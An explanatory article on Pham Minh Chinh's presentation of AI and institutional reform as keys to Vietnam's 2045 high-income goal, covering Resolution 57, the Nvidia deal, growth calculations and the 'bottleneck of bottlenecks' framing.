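# Pham Minh Chinh on AI as a strategic priority for Vietnam's growth

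## Who is Pham Minh Chinh, and what does "breakthrough" mean in Vietnamese politics?

Pham Minh Chinh was Prime Minister of Vietnam from 5 April 2021 to 7 April 2026. In his later years in office he presented artificial intelligence (AI), digital transformation and innovation as ways to make Vietnam a high-income country by 2045, and he named weak institutions as the main obstacle. In Vietnamese official usage, "digital transformation" means moving government, business and public services onto digital systems and shared data. "Institutions" mainly means laws, regulations and procedures, plus the bodies that apply them.

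Chinh became prime minister at 62, after a career in the security services and the Communist Party rather than in economic management. He held posts in the Ministry of Public Security before the Party put him in charge of Quang Ninh, a province on the Chinese border. His administrative reforms there helped the economy, according to The Independent's *Vietnam National Assembly selects prime minister, president* (2021). He joined the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, in 2016, and ran the Party's personnel commission until he took office.

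The National Assembly elected Chinh prime minister with 462 of the 466 votes cast, according to People's Army Newspaper's *New prime minister takes oath of office*. He finished the term of his predecessor, Nguyen Xuan Phuc, and in July 2021 a new assembly elected him to a full five-year term. The Independent wrote that the deputies "rubber stamped" choices the Party had made at its congress in January. On 7 April 2026 the assembly chose Le Minh Hung, a former central bank governor, to succeed him. Thai Ha (2026) reported in *Le Minh Hung elected as Vietnam's Prime Minister* that Chinh had completed his term and retired.

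### Who sets the line and who carries it out

Policy in Vietnam usually passes from the Party to the state, as that appointment did. Article 4 of the constitution, translated in Constitute's *Viet Nam 1992 (rev. 2013)* (2013), makes the Party "the leading force of the State and society". The constitutional text in Vietnam Law Magazine gives the National Assembly the power to make laws and decide the country's main economic goals, but in practice the Party leadership settles the general line first. The prime minister then has to turn that line into draft laws, decisions and numerical targets, and get ministries and provinces to meet them.

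The Party usually sets out its line in a Politburo resolution, which is not law. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Promulgation of Legal Documents No. 64/2025/QH15* (2025) lists all the country's legal documents, from the constitution down to the decisions of local committees, and does not include Party resolutions. They still bind the government, because the same law defines a state policy as a set of solutions "in conformity with the Party's guidelines and policies" and puts the Party's leadership first among the principles for drafting any legal document. Ministers and provincial leaders are also Party members, subject to Party discipline.

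Decisions of the Prime Minister do appear on the list. He uses them to regulate matters that higher laws leave to him, to run the administration from the centre down to the localities, and to check how ministries carry out Party guidelines. Many decisions set no rules for the public at all. They promulgate a strategy and share out the work, like the Prime Minister of Vietnam's *National Strategy on the Fourth Industrial Revolution through 2030* (2020), which came with an order that ministers and provincial chairpersons "shall implement this Decision". (The "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is a common label for the spread of AI, robotics, connected devices and similar technologies.)

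A prime-ministerial directive is not on the list. It is an instruction to officials about what to do and by when, and it creates no new legal rule, but it can be stronger than that suggests. In July 2021, during a severe COVID-19 outbreak, Chinh ordered social distancing in Ho Chi Minh City and across the southern provinces on the terms of the existing Directive 16.

The preamble to Vietnam's first AI strategy lists the steps from Party resolution to government decision. The Politburo adopted a resolution on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in September 2019, the government followed with a programme of action in April 2020, and the Prime Minister's decision came in January 2021, sixteen months after the resolution. However, VietnamPlus' *"Four pillars" for Vietnam's rise*, a 2025 commentary by the state news agency, acknowledged that some Party policies had "yet to be fully or promptly institutionalised",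 meaning written into law.

A prime minister's freedom to shape policy depends on who leads the Party. To Lam has led it since August 2024. The political scientist Nguyen Khac Giang, in Asialink's *Banker in the hot seat* (2026), called him the most powerful general secretary since Vietnam began its market reforms in the 1980s, and argued that this concentration of power leaves a prime minister less room in economic decisions. Giang was writing about Hung, however, and contrasted him with Chinh, who had spent decades building support across public security, the Central Committee and the provinces. Chinh therefore probably did more than carry out the Party's decisions, though for his last twenty months in office he worked under an unusually strong general secretary.

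### The goals for 2030 and 2045

Chinh mentioned two dates, 2030 and 2045, in almost everything he said about technology. Vietnam aims to be a developing country with modern industry and upper-middle income by 2030, a hundred years after the Communist Party was founded. The 2045 goal is for it to be a developed, high-income country a hundred years after Ho Chi Minh declared independence and founded the present state.

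Chinh inherited both goals from the Party, which adopted them at its congress in early 2021, before he became prime minister. The high-income target already appears in *Regarding the determination of strategic breakthroughs in Vietnam's socio-economic development strategy*, which the Party's theoretical journal, Communist Review, published while the strategy for 2021–2030 was still under discussion.

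### A breakthrough is something the Party plans

In English, a breakthrough is normally something that has already happened, such as a discovery. The Vietnamese term, *đột phá*, can also mean this, but in Party documents it mostly refers to the future. A strategic breakthrough is a field that the leadership chooses for concentrated effort because it expects progress there to enable progress elsewhere. Calling a field a breakthrough gives it priority but doesn't imply any results.

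The article in Communist Review sets out six ways of choosing such fields, such as starting from the country's competitive advantages or from the sectors that already drive growth. For 2011–2020, according to the article, Vietnam had mainly started from "bottlenecks". Under this method, the state identifies the economy's basic weaknesses, traces their causes, draws up possible remedies, and then selects those likely to act on the causes most strongly. The article acknowledges that a state working this way tends to react to trouble that is already visible. The method also explains why bottlenecks and breakthroughs appear together in Vietnamese speeches, since a breakthrough is the remedy chosen for a bottleneck. Leaders later applied the same thinking when they called institutions the "bottleneck of bottlenecks".

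The Party's three strategic breakthroughs, which date from its Eleventh Congress in January 2011, are institutions, infrastructure and human resources. In the abstract of *Some issues on the three strategic breakthroughs for the period 2011-2020*, the economist Nguyen Ke Tuan quotes the congress's reasoning that market institutions, workforce quality and infrastructure "remain factors hindering the development".

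The Party had also named three breakthroughs ten years earlier, at its 2001 congress, as Nguyễn Tấn Dũng recalled in *Prime Minister raises central tasks for new Cabinet*, an article he wrote as prime minister after the 2011 congress. Two of them, market institutions and human resources, were much the same as in 2011. The third was reform of the state apparatus and its way of working. In 2011 the Party made administrative reform part of the first breakthrough, market institutions, and added infrastructure, mainly transport and the big cities, as a separate breakthrough. Neither set included AI. Dũng admitted that the 2001 set had fallen short because officials had not carried it out with enough drive, a complaint that Vietnamese leaders were still making in Chinh's time.

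The ranking of the three breakthroughs has also changed. In *New mindset key to resolving institutional bottlenecks, promote growth*, the journalists Dinh Vu and Minh Hue (2024) said to the economist Nguyen Dinh Cung in November 2024 that Vietnam had treated institutional reform as the "breakthrough of breakthroughs" since 2011. Institutions were listed first in 2011, but Dung, then head of government, called human resources "the most important among three breakthroughs" in his article, arguing that people create the institutions and plan the roads. The journalists were probably projecting a later emphasis back onto 2011.

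The Party kept the three breakthroughs in its draft strategy for 2021–2030, with more attention to digital infrastructure, according to VOV World's report on the debate over the draft, *Vietnam's strategic breakthroughs in the next ten years*. Chinh therefore inherited terms that were at least a decade old.

### The AI strategy of 2021

Chinh also inherited Vietnam's first AI strategy, Decision 127, which was issued on 26 January 2021, ten weeks before his election. VGP, the government's news service, credited it to Phuc in *National strategy on AI research and application* (2021). Chinh was indirectly connected to it as a member of the Politburo that adopted the 2019 resolution behind it.

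*The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application Through 2030* (2021), from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, already links "breakthrough" to AI in its English text. Its opening viewpoint is that AI contributes to "a breakthrough development of production capacity", to national competitiveness and to growth. The first of its five strategic orientations is a legal framework for AI, ahead of data, computing power and skills. So the idea that rules must come before technology was in writing before Chinh spoke for the government.

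The targets were much more specific than the funding plans. By 2025 Vietnam was to rank among the top five countries in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, and the top 60 in the world in AI research, development and application, with five AI brands of regional standing. By 2030 it was to reach the top four in ASEAN and the top 50 in the world, with ten brands, three national centres for data storage and high-performance computing, and 50 open data sets. The Ministry of Finance was to "balance and arrange funds" in accordance with the law. OECD's *National Strategy on R&D and Application of AI*, an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, lists seventeen responsible bodies but gives no budget estimate and records no evaluation as of July 2024.

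### Resolution 57

In his last sixteen months in office, Chinh cited Resolution 57 more than any other document. To Lam signed this resolution on science, technology, innovation and digital transformation for the Party's Politburo on 22 December 2024. In the government's English translation, available in VnEconomy's *Politburo's Resolution on science and technology, innovation, and digital transformation* (2024), the Politburo calls the development of these fields "a breakthrough of top importance". The resolution follows the old pattern by opening with a list of weaknesses: slow progress, a shortage of skilled people, patchy digital infrastructure, and institutions that have not met requirements.

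The Politburo added data and "strategic technologies" to the three familiar breakthrough areas of institutions, human resources and infrastructure, and treated institutions as the "prerequisite" to be put right first. It also wanted lawmakers to give up the idea that the state should ban whatever it cannot manage. It called for room to experiment, including exemption from liability when a trial of new technology loses money for objective reasons.

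The resolution sets many targets for 2030. Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain, is to account for over 55 percent of economic growth. The digital economy is to make up at least 30 percent of GDP, and research and development spending is to reach 2 percent of GDP. At least 3 percent of the state budget is to go to science, innovation and digital transformation every year. The target for the digital economy rises to half of GDP for 2045.

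The headline target for AI is for Vietnam to rank among the top three countries in Southeast Asia for AI research and development by 2030, one place higher than the 2021 strategy aimed for. Otherwise, AI is mostly listed with other fields. It is one of several technologies that Vietnam should gradually master, along with blockchain, semiconductors and satellite communication, and one of about ten fields that a planned fund for strategic industries should favour, after defence, space, energy, the environment and biotechnology. The Politburo also asked for advanced AI training centres and for AI applications built on large data sets.

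That is a good deal, but it does not support the claim in *AI ecosystem being shaped through Resolution 57* (2026), published by the state newspaper Viet Nam News, that AI had been "placed at the centre" of national development strategy since the resolution. The emphasis on AI grew afterwards. The Party congress of January 2026 named semiconductors and AI as priority technologies, according to the summary in the Consulate General of Vietnam in Shanghai's *14th National Party Congress adopts resolution*. In August 2026, after Chinh had left office, the government approved a new AI strategy, which Kim Loan's *Gov't approves National AI Strategy* (2026) tied directly to the 2045 goal. The strategy keeps the top-three target and the figure of ten Vietnamese AI brands, and it treats institutions and AI governance as the "breakthroughs".

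### How Chinh's words reach a foreign reader

Most of what outsiders can read of Chinh comes from news organisations that belong to the Vietnamese state or the Party. Few of his speeches are available as full English transcripts. They usually appear in news reports that mix paraphrase with short translated quotations.

Coverage of his first speech as prime minister is typical. The army newspaper paraphrased it, and so did the police newspaper, Công an Nhân dân, in *Politburo member Pham Minh Chinh sworn in as new Prime Minister* (2021). *Vietnam picks new PM and president for next 5 years* (Onishi, 2021), a foreign report, does quote him, beginning: "The Prime Minister clearly recognizes his responsibility". It is unclear from the English alone whether Chinh referred to himself by his title, as a formal Vietnamese speech allows, or the quotation marks enclose somebody's summary. A foreign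 report is also not necessarily independent, since agencies abroad reprint Vietnamese copy. Malaysia's national agency, Bernama, did so when it reported the election of Chinh's successor in *Vietnam National Assembly Elects Le Minh Hung As Prime Minister* (2026).

English translations can also differ in wording, even for official texts. In the government's English version of Resolution 57, science and technology are "the decisive factor" in development. In another translation, the Communist Party of Vietnam's *Breakthroughs in the development of science, technology, innovation, and national digital transformation* (2024), they are "a decisive factor". The "breakthrough of top importance" becomes a "top strategic breakthrough" in VietnamPlus' *Breakthroughs under Resolution 57*. An argument about Chinh's priorities is therefore very weak if it depends on the word "the" or "top" in an English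 report.

These sources are good evidence of Chinh's public position, because state media had every reason to report it as he wanted. They are even better evidence of what he ordered, where there is a signed document with a number and a deadline. They are poor evidence of his private convictions, because repeating the Party's line is part of a prime minister's job, and Chinh belonged to the body that adopted Resolution 57. His successor, Hung, also repeated the Party's line within three months of taking over. *Institutional improvement key to driving innovation* (Viet Nam News, 2026) reports him reiterating To Lam's view that Vietnam needs a new breakthrough in its institutions. We learn more about Chinh himself from passages where he went beyond the Party's text or preceded it, by choosing his own example, fixing a date or ranking one priority above another, though a speechwriter may have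 contributed even to these.

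## How did Chinh expect AI to help make Vietnam a high-income country?

Chinh expected AI to raise productivity, which would keep the economy growing fast enough to meet the 2045 goal. He did not lay out the whole argument in any of his main speeches on growth, so a reader has to assemble it from remarks he made between June 2024 and March 2026. He named AI in some of them but more often spoke of science, technology or digital transformation in general.

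### From a world trend to a driver of growth

In June 2024 Chinh spoke in Dalian, China, at a meeting of the World Economic Forum, which published the full text as *Address by Viet Nam Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh*. He mentioned AI twice, both times in a list. He named it once as an example of technological change, which he counted among three forces shaping the world, and once alongside skilled workers and the Fourth Industrial Revolution in a list of areas for future growth. He made no claim about what AI would do for Vietnam. He credited the country's success to "Reform, Innovation and Integration", put its 2023 income at $4,300 per person, and did not mention 2045.

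Chinh was much more definite by 14 December 2024, when he chaired the first meeting of a national committee on the semiconductor industry. As the journalist Phạm Đông reported in *Digital transformation is at the core of developing artificial intelligence*, Chinh told the committee that digital transformation was very broad, but its core was AI research and development based on data. He said Vietnam's AI must rest on Vietnam's data. He also wanted officials to show "breakthrough thinking" about new growth drivers, and put AI first among them, ahead of cloud computing and the Internet of Things (machines and devices that exchange data online).

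This was eight days before the Politburo adopted Resolution 57, where AI is one technology among several, so Chinh put more weight on AI than the Party's text did. The point about data may not have been his own. Nine days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the American company Nvidia, which sells the chips used to process data for AI, had called Vietnam's data a natural resource during a visit to Hanoi. "The AI of Vietnam should be processed here, built here, operated here," he said, according to AFP's *Nvidia signs deal to establish AI centre in Vietnam* (2024).

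Chinh repeated the point about Vietnamese data in Davos on 21 January 2025, in a public conversation with Gillian Tett of the Financial Times. Two state outlets reported his other remark about AI differently. VietnamPlus' *PM addresses special policy dialogue at WEF meeting in Davos* reported that he wanted the new era to go with "intelligent minds and data-driven infrastructure", while VGP's *Prime Minister shares Viet Nam's vision for innovation* (2025) had "artificial intelligence and database". These are probably two translations of the same Vietnamese words. Both outlets connected the 2045 goal to science and technology, innovation and digital transformation, but not to AI by name.

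Ten months later he again spoke in general terms. At the Autumn Economic Forum in Ho Chi Minh City on 26 November 2025, he said that science and technology would be the primary driver of Vietnam's rise to developed status by 2045. The state news agency's report, VNA's *Sci-tech is key to reaching developed nation status by 2045* (2025), does not mention AI. In February 2026 he named AI as a pillar of double-digit growth, according to Công Thương's *Prime Minister* (2026). But on 27 March 2026, eleven days before he left office, he mentioned it to a conference of business leaders only as a tool for starting small companies, according to VOV's *PM lays stress on business role in new growth model* (2026). People's Army Newspaper's account of the same speech lists seven new growth drivers, including the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft, but AI is not among them. He may have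 said more about AI than these reports include.

Chinh treated AI as one source of the growth that Vietnam needed, though sometimes as the most important of the new sources. He does not call AI itself a breakthrough in any of these reports. He used the word in December 2024 for economic growth and for the way officials think, and in March 2026 for infrastructure and for science and technology as a whole.

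### The Nvidia agreement

Nvidia was Chinh's main example of how foreign technology would help. He visited its headquarters in September 2023, and more than a year of talks followed, according to VAN's *Vietnam partners with Nvidia to establish two AI research and data centers* (2024). On 5 December 2024, he and Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang watched the signing of an agreement to set up an AI research and development centre and an AI data centre in Vietnam.

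VietnamPlus reported that Chinh urged Nvidia to transfer technology, train workers and build AI infrastructure, and to help with cloud computing, space exploration and marine technology. The company's plans were narrower. NVIDIA (2024) announced that it would use the research centre to develop software, drawing on Vietnam's engineers, and to work with local companies, universities and government agencies to spread the use of AI. Huang said that Nvidia had already invested over $250 million in the country and had bought VinBrain, an AI company belonging to the Vietnamese conglomerate Vingroup. Seven weeks later, in Davos, Chinh cited Nvidia and Samsung as evidence that Vietnam had become an important partner in research.

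It is unclear how much has been achieved so far. In September 2025, *Vietnam urges Nvidia to deepen AI partnership* (The Investor, 2025) still described both centres in the future tense. The World Bank economist Hai-Anh Dang counts the research centre as open since late 2024 in *Judicious Use of AI Can Help Vietnam Become a High-income Country* (Dang, 2026), but that is also when Nvidia announced it. According to *Sau một năm tăng trưởng 130% tại Việt Nam, NVIDIA tiết lộ* (Phan, 2026), Nvidia's business in Vietnam grew 130 percent in a year, and in June 2026 one of its vice-presidents, Steven Truong, spoke of making Hanoi an AI centre. FPT, a Vietnamese technology company that works with Nvidia, now owns the supercomputers ranked 36th and 38th in the world.

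In August 2026 another Nvidia executive met the science minister and proposed four areas of cooperation: Vietnamese language models, computing capacity, training and start-ups, and access to foreign markets. He estimated that Vietnam was running 10,000 to 15,000 graphics processors, the chips used for AI, against 50,000 to 60,000 in South Korea. The minister told his staff to work with Nvidia on an action plan with tasks, resources and a timetable. The account of the meeting by Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, *NVIDIA proposes four strategic pillars for cooperation with Viet Nam* (2026), mentions neither of the centres agreed in 2024. Twenty months after the signing, Vietnam had more chips and a growing commercial relationship with Nvidia, but there is little sign of the technology transfer that Chinh had asked for.

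### The steps of the argument

Put together, Chinh's remarks make an argument in four steps:

1. Vietnam's old sources of growth are no longer enough.
2. AI raises productivity.
3. Higher productivity sustains growth of 10 percent or more a year.
4. Growth at that rate makes Vietnam a high-income country by 2045.

He argued most fully that the old sources of growth are running out. In March 2026 he told business leaders that Vietnam could no longer rely on exports, investment and consumption, citing trade protectionism, wars, climate change, an ageing population and the depletion of natural resources. Some economists shared this view. At a forum in December 2025, Bui Quang Tuan of the Vietnam Economic Science Association said that the country had gradually used up the gains from natural resources, capital and cheap labour, according to *Realizing the economic growth target of 10%* (Tuyết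 Lan, 2025).

Recent growth doesn't bear this out yet. Exports rose by more than 15 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) credits Vietnam's rise in income to "an export-led model". Export-led growth was still very strong when Chinh left office. His point holds only as a forecast that exports and investment will not deliver growth of 10 percent a year, or will not keep doing so for two decades.

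Chinh assumed that AI raises productivity. He called AI a growth driver without explaining which industries would use it, for what, or how much they would gain. In Phạm Đông's report of the December 2024 speech, economic growth raises labour productivity, rather than the other way round.

At the December 2025 forum, Chinh called the target of double-digit growth "well-founded and feasible" and denied that it was a "formal or subjective figure". As evidence, he said the economy had proved resilient, with inflation and debt under control. This suggests that Vietnam can afford to invest more, but it doesn't show that productivity will rise faster.

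The Party linked double-digit growth to the 2045 goal and set a target of at least 10 percent a year for 2026–2030. Chinh called it an "order of the nation". His deputy finance minister, Cao Anh Tuan, explained at the March conference that without such growth Vietnam risked falling behind and getting stuck in the middle-income trap, where a country escapes poverty but stalls before it becomes rich.

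### How fast does Vietnam have to grow?

The World Bank sorts countries by gross national income per head, roughly what their residents earn, in current US dollars. In its July 2026 list, the upper-middle-income band runs from $4,636 to $14,375 (Ang, 2026). Vietnam entered that band with $4,970, so it met the income part of its 2030 goal about four years early, three months after Chinh retired.

Raising a country's income from about $5,000 to $14,000 in twenty years takes growth of about 5.3 percent a year. With the exact figures, the rate is closer to 5.5 percent, which is the one Dang uses. Dang puts Vietnam's average growth for 2011–2024 at about 5 percent. At that rate, the country would cross today's threshold in 2047, two years late.

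However, the World Bank raises the threshold every year for inflation. If it rises by 2 percent a year, $14,000 becomes about $20,800 by 2045, and Vietnam's income per head has to grow by 7.4 percent a year to reach it. This is much easier than it sounds because the 7.4 percent is in current dollars, so rising prices in Vietnam count towards it unless the Vietnamese currency loses value at the same rate. In current dollars, income per head rose by 10.7 percent in 2025.

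Pham Minh Thuy of the Academy of Finance in Hanoi argues in *Early achievement of a development goal* (2026) that calls for 8 to 10 percent growth until 2045 come from confusing income in current dollars with growth after inflation. His team calculates that GDP growth of 5 percent a year after inflation would be enough, and that 8 percent would bring Vietnam to high income by 2037. These estimates are rough. They assume that conditions stay much as they were in 2015–2025, and they are unevenly spaced, since raising growth from 5 to 6 percent saves one year while raising it from 6 to 7 percent saves five. But Thuy and Dang, working separately, both arrive at a required rate of around 5 percent, although one figure is for total growth and the other for growth per person.

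The 2045 income goal does not depend on double-digit growth. If income per head did grow by 10 percent a year until 2030, it would reach about $8,000, and 4 percent a year would then be enough to meet the goal over the remaining fifteen years. Thuy warns that to reach 10 percent, the government would probably have to expand public investment and the budget deficit and accept poorer returns, which could cause inflation.

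Officials mostly answered this kind of doubt by insisting that growth meet other conditions too. Cao Anh Tuan said that the target was "not just about speed" and also required a different growth model. On 2 April 2026, the Communist Party of Vietnam's Central Committee confirmed the 10 percent target in *Kết luận Hội nghị lần thứ hai Ban Chấp hành Trung ương* (2026) and tied it to low inflation and economic stability. Neither answer explains why 6 or 7 percent would not be enough. A better defence is that a high target leaves a margin for bad years, such as the pandemic years of Chinh's own term, and that becoming a developed country takes more than reaching an income threshold.

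### How much of the growth could come from AI?

Vietnam's economy grew by 8.02 percent in 2025, to $514 billion, according to VGP's *Viet Nam posts 8.02% GDP growth in 2025* (2026). The statistics office attributed the growth mainly to services and industrial production. The national chamber of commerce, VCCI (2026), reported that industry and construction grew fastest, by 9.7 percent.

Total factor productivity is a better test, since AI is supposed to get more out of the same labour and capital. In *Đánh giá 5 năm thực hiện Chiến lược phát triển kinh tế* (2026), a review of the first half of the 2021–2030 strategy, the Party estimated that productivity contributed about 47 percent of growth in 2021–2025. Growth averaged 6.2 percent a year, so productivity added about 2.9 percentage points. Resolution 57 sets a target of over 55 percent by 2030. If the economy also grows by 10 percent a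 year, productivity would have to add about 5.5 points a year to reach that target, nearly twice as much as before.

The 47 percent also includes gains from better roads, recovery from the pandemic and people leaving farms for factories, so it would be wrong to credit it to AI. Agriculture's share of employment fell from 33 to 26 percent in those five years. The Party listed AI and semiconductors among the fields that had "not truly become" new drivers of growth. It also acknowledged that the growth model had changed little and that Vietnam still needed 6.4 units of investment for each extra unit of output, which it blamed partly on COVID-19 and heavy infrastructure spending.

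The Central Committee was blunter in April 2026, five days before Chinh left office, when it concluded that science, technology, innovation and digital transformation had not yet contributed much to growth. Chinh had called these same fields the main force behind Vietnam's rise. He was talking about the next twenty years and the Committee about the last five, so the two statements don't conflict, but he had no record of AI-led growth in Vietnam to build on.

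A team led by Tran Tho Dat, a former president of the National Economics University in Hanoi, expects AI to add between 0.72 and 2.05 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, according to Viet Nam News' *AI and Việt Nam's growth challenge* (2026). More than half of the effect could come from four sectors: information technology, finance, science and technology, and manufacturing. Even the lowest estimate would cover the half-point gap between Vietnam's past growth and the growth its 2045 goal requires. But raising growth from the 6.2 percent of 2021–2025 to 10 percent would take another 3.8 points, and the most optimistic scenario supplies only about half of that.

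Dang reaches a similar view by a different method. Because there is no history of AI-led growth, Dang draws on studies of the internet. In rich countries, each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people with broadband raised annual growth in income per head by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. Treating AI adoption in the same way, Dang finds that it could bring high-income status forward by two to four years. In the middle scenario, this would be roughly enough for Vietnam to meet its 2045 target. Dang calls these results illustrations, and assumes that the boost from AI lasts for the whole period, although the boost from mobile broadband faded after several years.

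Other evidence suggests a much smaller effect. Dang cites a study of Danish workplaces that found no change in earnings or hours two years after chatbots arrived, and an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise American productivity by less than 1 percent over a decade. The Danish study covers an early period, and AI has improved enormously since then. Dang gives the example of an OpenAI model that refuted a decades-old mathematical conjecture in 2026.

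Vietnam's bigger difficulty is probably what its companies can do with the technology. Over a quarter of working-age people were using AI tools by early 2026, and the share was rising faster than in any other low- or middle-income country. But Vietnam has only about 300 AI specialists with doctoral training, and it spends about 0.4 percent of GDP on research and development, a fifth of the Resolution 57 target. Foreign-owned firms that assemble hardware for export bring in 87 percent of the digital industry's revenue. If that doesn't change, much of the gain from AI could go to foreign companies.

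Chinh's successor, Le Minh Hung, set targets for AI's economic contribution in the AI strategy he approved in August 2026. The strategy aims for the "AI economy" to make up around 6 percent of GDP by 2030, with $5 billion in exports, according to Viet Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026). The GDP target is ambitious, since the entire digital economy made up 14.02 percent of GDP in 2025, as Thạch Lam reported in *Digital economy accounts for more than 14% of GDP*.

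Still, an AI economy worth 6 percent of GDP would not be enough to produce double-digit growth. If GDP grew by 10 percent a year from 2025, it would reach about $828 billion in 2030, not counting inflation, and the AI economy would be worth about $50 billion. Even if all of that were additional output, it would account for only about a sixth of the increase in GDP. The larger effect would have to come from other industries using AI, where the government wants labour productivity to rise by 10 to 15 percent. The government presumably means a gain on top of the normal trend, because labour productivity across the economy was already rising by 5.2 percent a year in 2021–2025.

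Ho Duc Thang, a member of the National Assembly's committee on culture and education, defends the government's reasoning. He argues that double-digit growth depends on productivity and that no technology is better placed than AI to raise it. Nguyen Dinh Truc, who directs the Institute of Vietnam and World Economy, doubts that the gains will come so easily. An employee may draft documents faster with AI while the company produces no more and still has to pay for the tools. Truc expects gains only where firms rebuild their processes around AI and have reliable data and people who can check the results. The government's targets of 60 percent of enterprises applying AI and every public employee using it weekly measure adoption rather than productivity gains. But the strategy also calls for measuring how well AI works in practice for small firms, household businesses and cooperatives, Kim Loan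 reported.

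## Why did he call institutions the main obstacle, and what did he order?

On 13 April 2025 Chinh told a government meeting on draft laws that institutions were "the bottleneck of all bottlenecks", but also the most solvable one, and that with the right approach Vietnam could turn its legal problems into competitive advantages, according to VOVWORLD's *Institutional reform is key to unlocking Vietnam's growth* (2025). On 23 May he explained to the National Assembly why it was solvable: "Since institutions are created by us, we must resolve institutional bottlenecks ourselves" (VOVWORLD, *Vietnam seeks bold institutional reform to boost economy*, 2025).

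This argument is reasonable when applied to the text of the law, because the assembly can change a law in a single session, while building a port or training an AI researcher takes years. But institutions also include the bodies that apply the law, and their habits are much harder to change.

### Who used the phrase first?

To Lam told the National Assembly on 21 October 2024 that among the country's three biggest bottlenecks, "the institutional framework is the bottleneck of bottlenecks", as translated in Doanh nghiệp Hội nhập's *Removing the "bottleneck of bottlenecks" to unlock production capacity* (2024). He also asked for legal frameworks for AI and other emerging fields, according to Việt Nam News' *Top leader highlights innovation in law-making to leverage growth potential* (2024).

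A month before that speech, Chinh had spoken only of removing "bottlenecks" in the law (Ha Van, 2024, *Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh*). On 9 November he told the cabinet that Vietnam could grow by double digits for decades if it cleared its institutional bottlenecks (Quang Minh, 2024, *Vietnam can achieve two-digit GDP growth if bottlenecks removed*). By 25 December he had taken up To Lam's phrase, saying that institutions were still the "bottleneck of bottlenecks" after all the time and money the government and the assembly had spent on reform (Thu Giang, *Institutions are still the bottleneck of bottlenecks*).

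He was using the matching phrase, "breakthrough of breakthroughs", by 4 December 2024, when he told ministers to oversee law-making in person, according to VietNamNet's *Prime Minister calls institutional reform the breakthrough of breakthroughs* (2024). He probably didn't coin it either, since the journalists Dinh Vu and Minh Hue had used it ten days earlier.

Chinh took the wording from the Party leader, but he had already been making the same complaint for over two years. In April 2022 he pointed out that the state had approved only seven of 111 master plans since adopting a planning law in late 2017, according to the World Bank's *Is Vietnam ready to modernize its institutions?* A month later, according to a 2025 VietNamNet commentary, he asked the National Assembly whether the "special mechanisms" that exempt particular provinces from national rules were still special if ten provinces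 wanted them, and suggested giving all provinces more freedom instead. The claim that institutions were the easiest bottleneck to remove seems to be his own.

### How rules hold back AI

The economist Nguyen Dinh Cung, a former director of the state's Central Institute for Economic Management, described to Dinh Vu and Minh Hue how approvals get stuck. An official who receives an application used to consult two or three other offices but now consults many more, and any of them can block it. Cung said officials do this out of fear, because the laws contradict each other so often that obeying one ministry's rules may mean breaking another's, or a law from ten years ago. He proposed judging officials by their results and punishing only those who act for personal gain.

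He was talking about investment projects in general, but an AI project is likely to be harder to approve than most, because officials have few precedents to rely on. The exemption from liability in Resolution 57 addresses the same fear.

Public procurement rules also change quickly. The assembly revised the Bidding Law in December 2024 and was already considering further changes five months later, according to VietNamNet. That makes it hard for a ministry to plan the purchase of an AI system that may take a year or more to specify, buy and install. Companies have a similar problem with regulation in general. In surveys by the national chamber of commerce, the share of companies that could usually predict changes in central rules fell from 15.75 percent in 2014 to 4.55 percent in 2021, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam's need for legislative innovation to foster economic growth*.

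The best-documented example is government data. Chinh wanted Vietnamese AI to run on Vietnamese data, but ministries and provinces hold much of it in separate systems. An AI service that checks a licence application may need population, land, tax and business records from four agencies. In July 2025 Chinh ordered ministries to develop 116 national and sectoral databases. According to an account published by the State Bank of Vietnam, he told all ministries and provinces at a later meeting to complete their databases by the last quarter of the year and make them "clean, live, unified and shared" from the centre to the grassroots.

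They missed the deadline, and in February 2026, 45 databases were still not connected to the National Data Centre, the state's central facility for storing and sharing data. Four key databases were incomplete. If the 45 were among the 116, nearly two in five of those databases remained unconnected. Chinh also asked then for mechanisms to value and exchange data, which suggests that agencies still lacked agreed terms for sharing it. In June 2026 the chamber of commerce was still asking agencies to link their data so that companies would not have to file the same documents on paper and online, according to Diễn đàn Doanh nghiệp (2026).

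Missing rules explain only part of this. Chinh also blamed poor coordination and a shortage of skilled people, and a new law does not by itself correct errors in a land register.

### The orders of 2024 and 2025

Chinh gave his first important order on the subject on 12 October 2024, nine days before To Lam's speech. At an event for National Digital Transformation Day, he adapted the Party's three strategic breakthroughs to technology and called for "digital institutions, digital infrastructure, and digital human resources". According to VTV's *PM urges implementation of 3 digital strategic breakthroughs* (2024), digital institutions meant a legal framework for conducting business and civil transactions digitally. For infrastructure, he wanted 5G mobile networks, more submarine cables and a national data centre in operation by the end of 2025. Digital human resources mainly meant training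 in digital skills that employers needed.

On 12 June 2025 he signed Decision 1131, which lists 11 groups of strategic technologies (Prime Minister of Vietnam, *Decision 1131/QD-TTg 2025 List of strategic technologies and strategic technology products*, 2025). The first group combines AI with virtual reality and digital twins (computer models of real objects or systems). Its products include Vietnamese large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), virtual assistants and specialised AI. AI chips are listed separately, under semiconductors.

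The science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, said in September 2025 that the list made AI a key priority, VietNamNet reported. It did, but AI shares that status with many other technologies. An appendix shows which technologies each of ten policy sectors should study and use, and it marks AI and four other groups for all ten. One of the four is aerospace, which is assigned even to ethnic and religious affairs. The decision sets no budget and no deadlines for any product. Still, it lists AI by name, while the previous list, from 2022, had only "digital technology", according to Khanh Phuong (2025), in *Gov't announces 11 strategic technology groups*.

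The list lasted just over a year. A decision of 30 April 2026 replaced it from 1 July. Hạ Chi's *Vietnam issues list of strategic technologies* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung signed the decision. The list now has ten groups, and AI is still in the first, alongside big data, cloud computing and blockchain, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam to facilitate list of 10 strategic technology groups from July 1* (2026).

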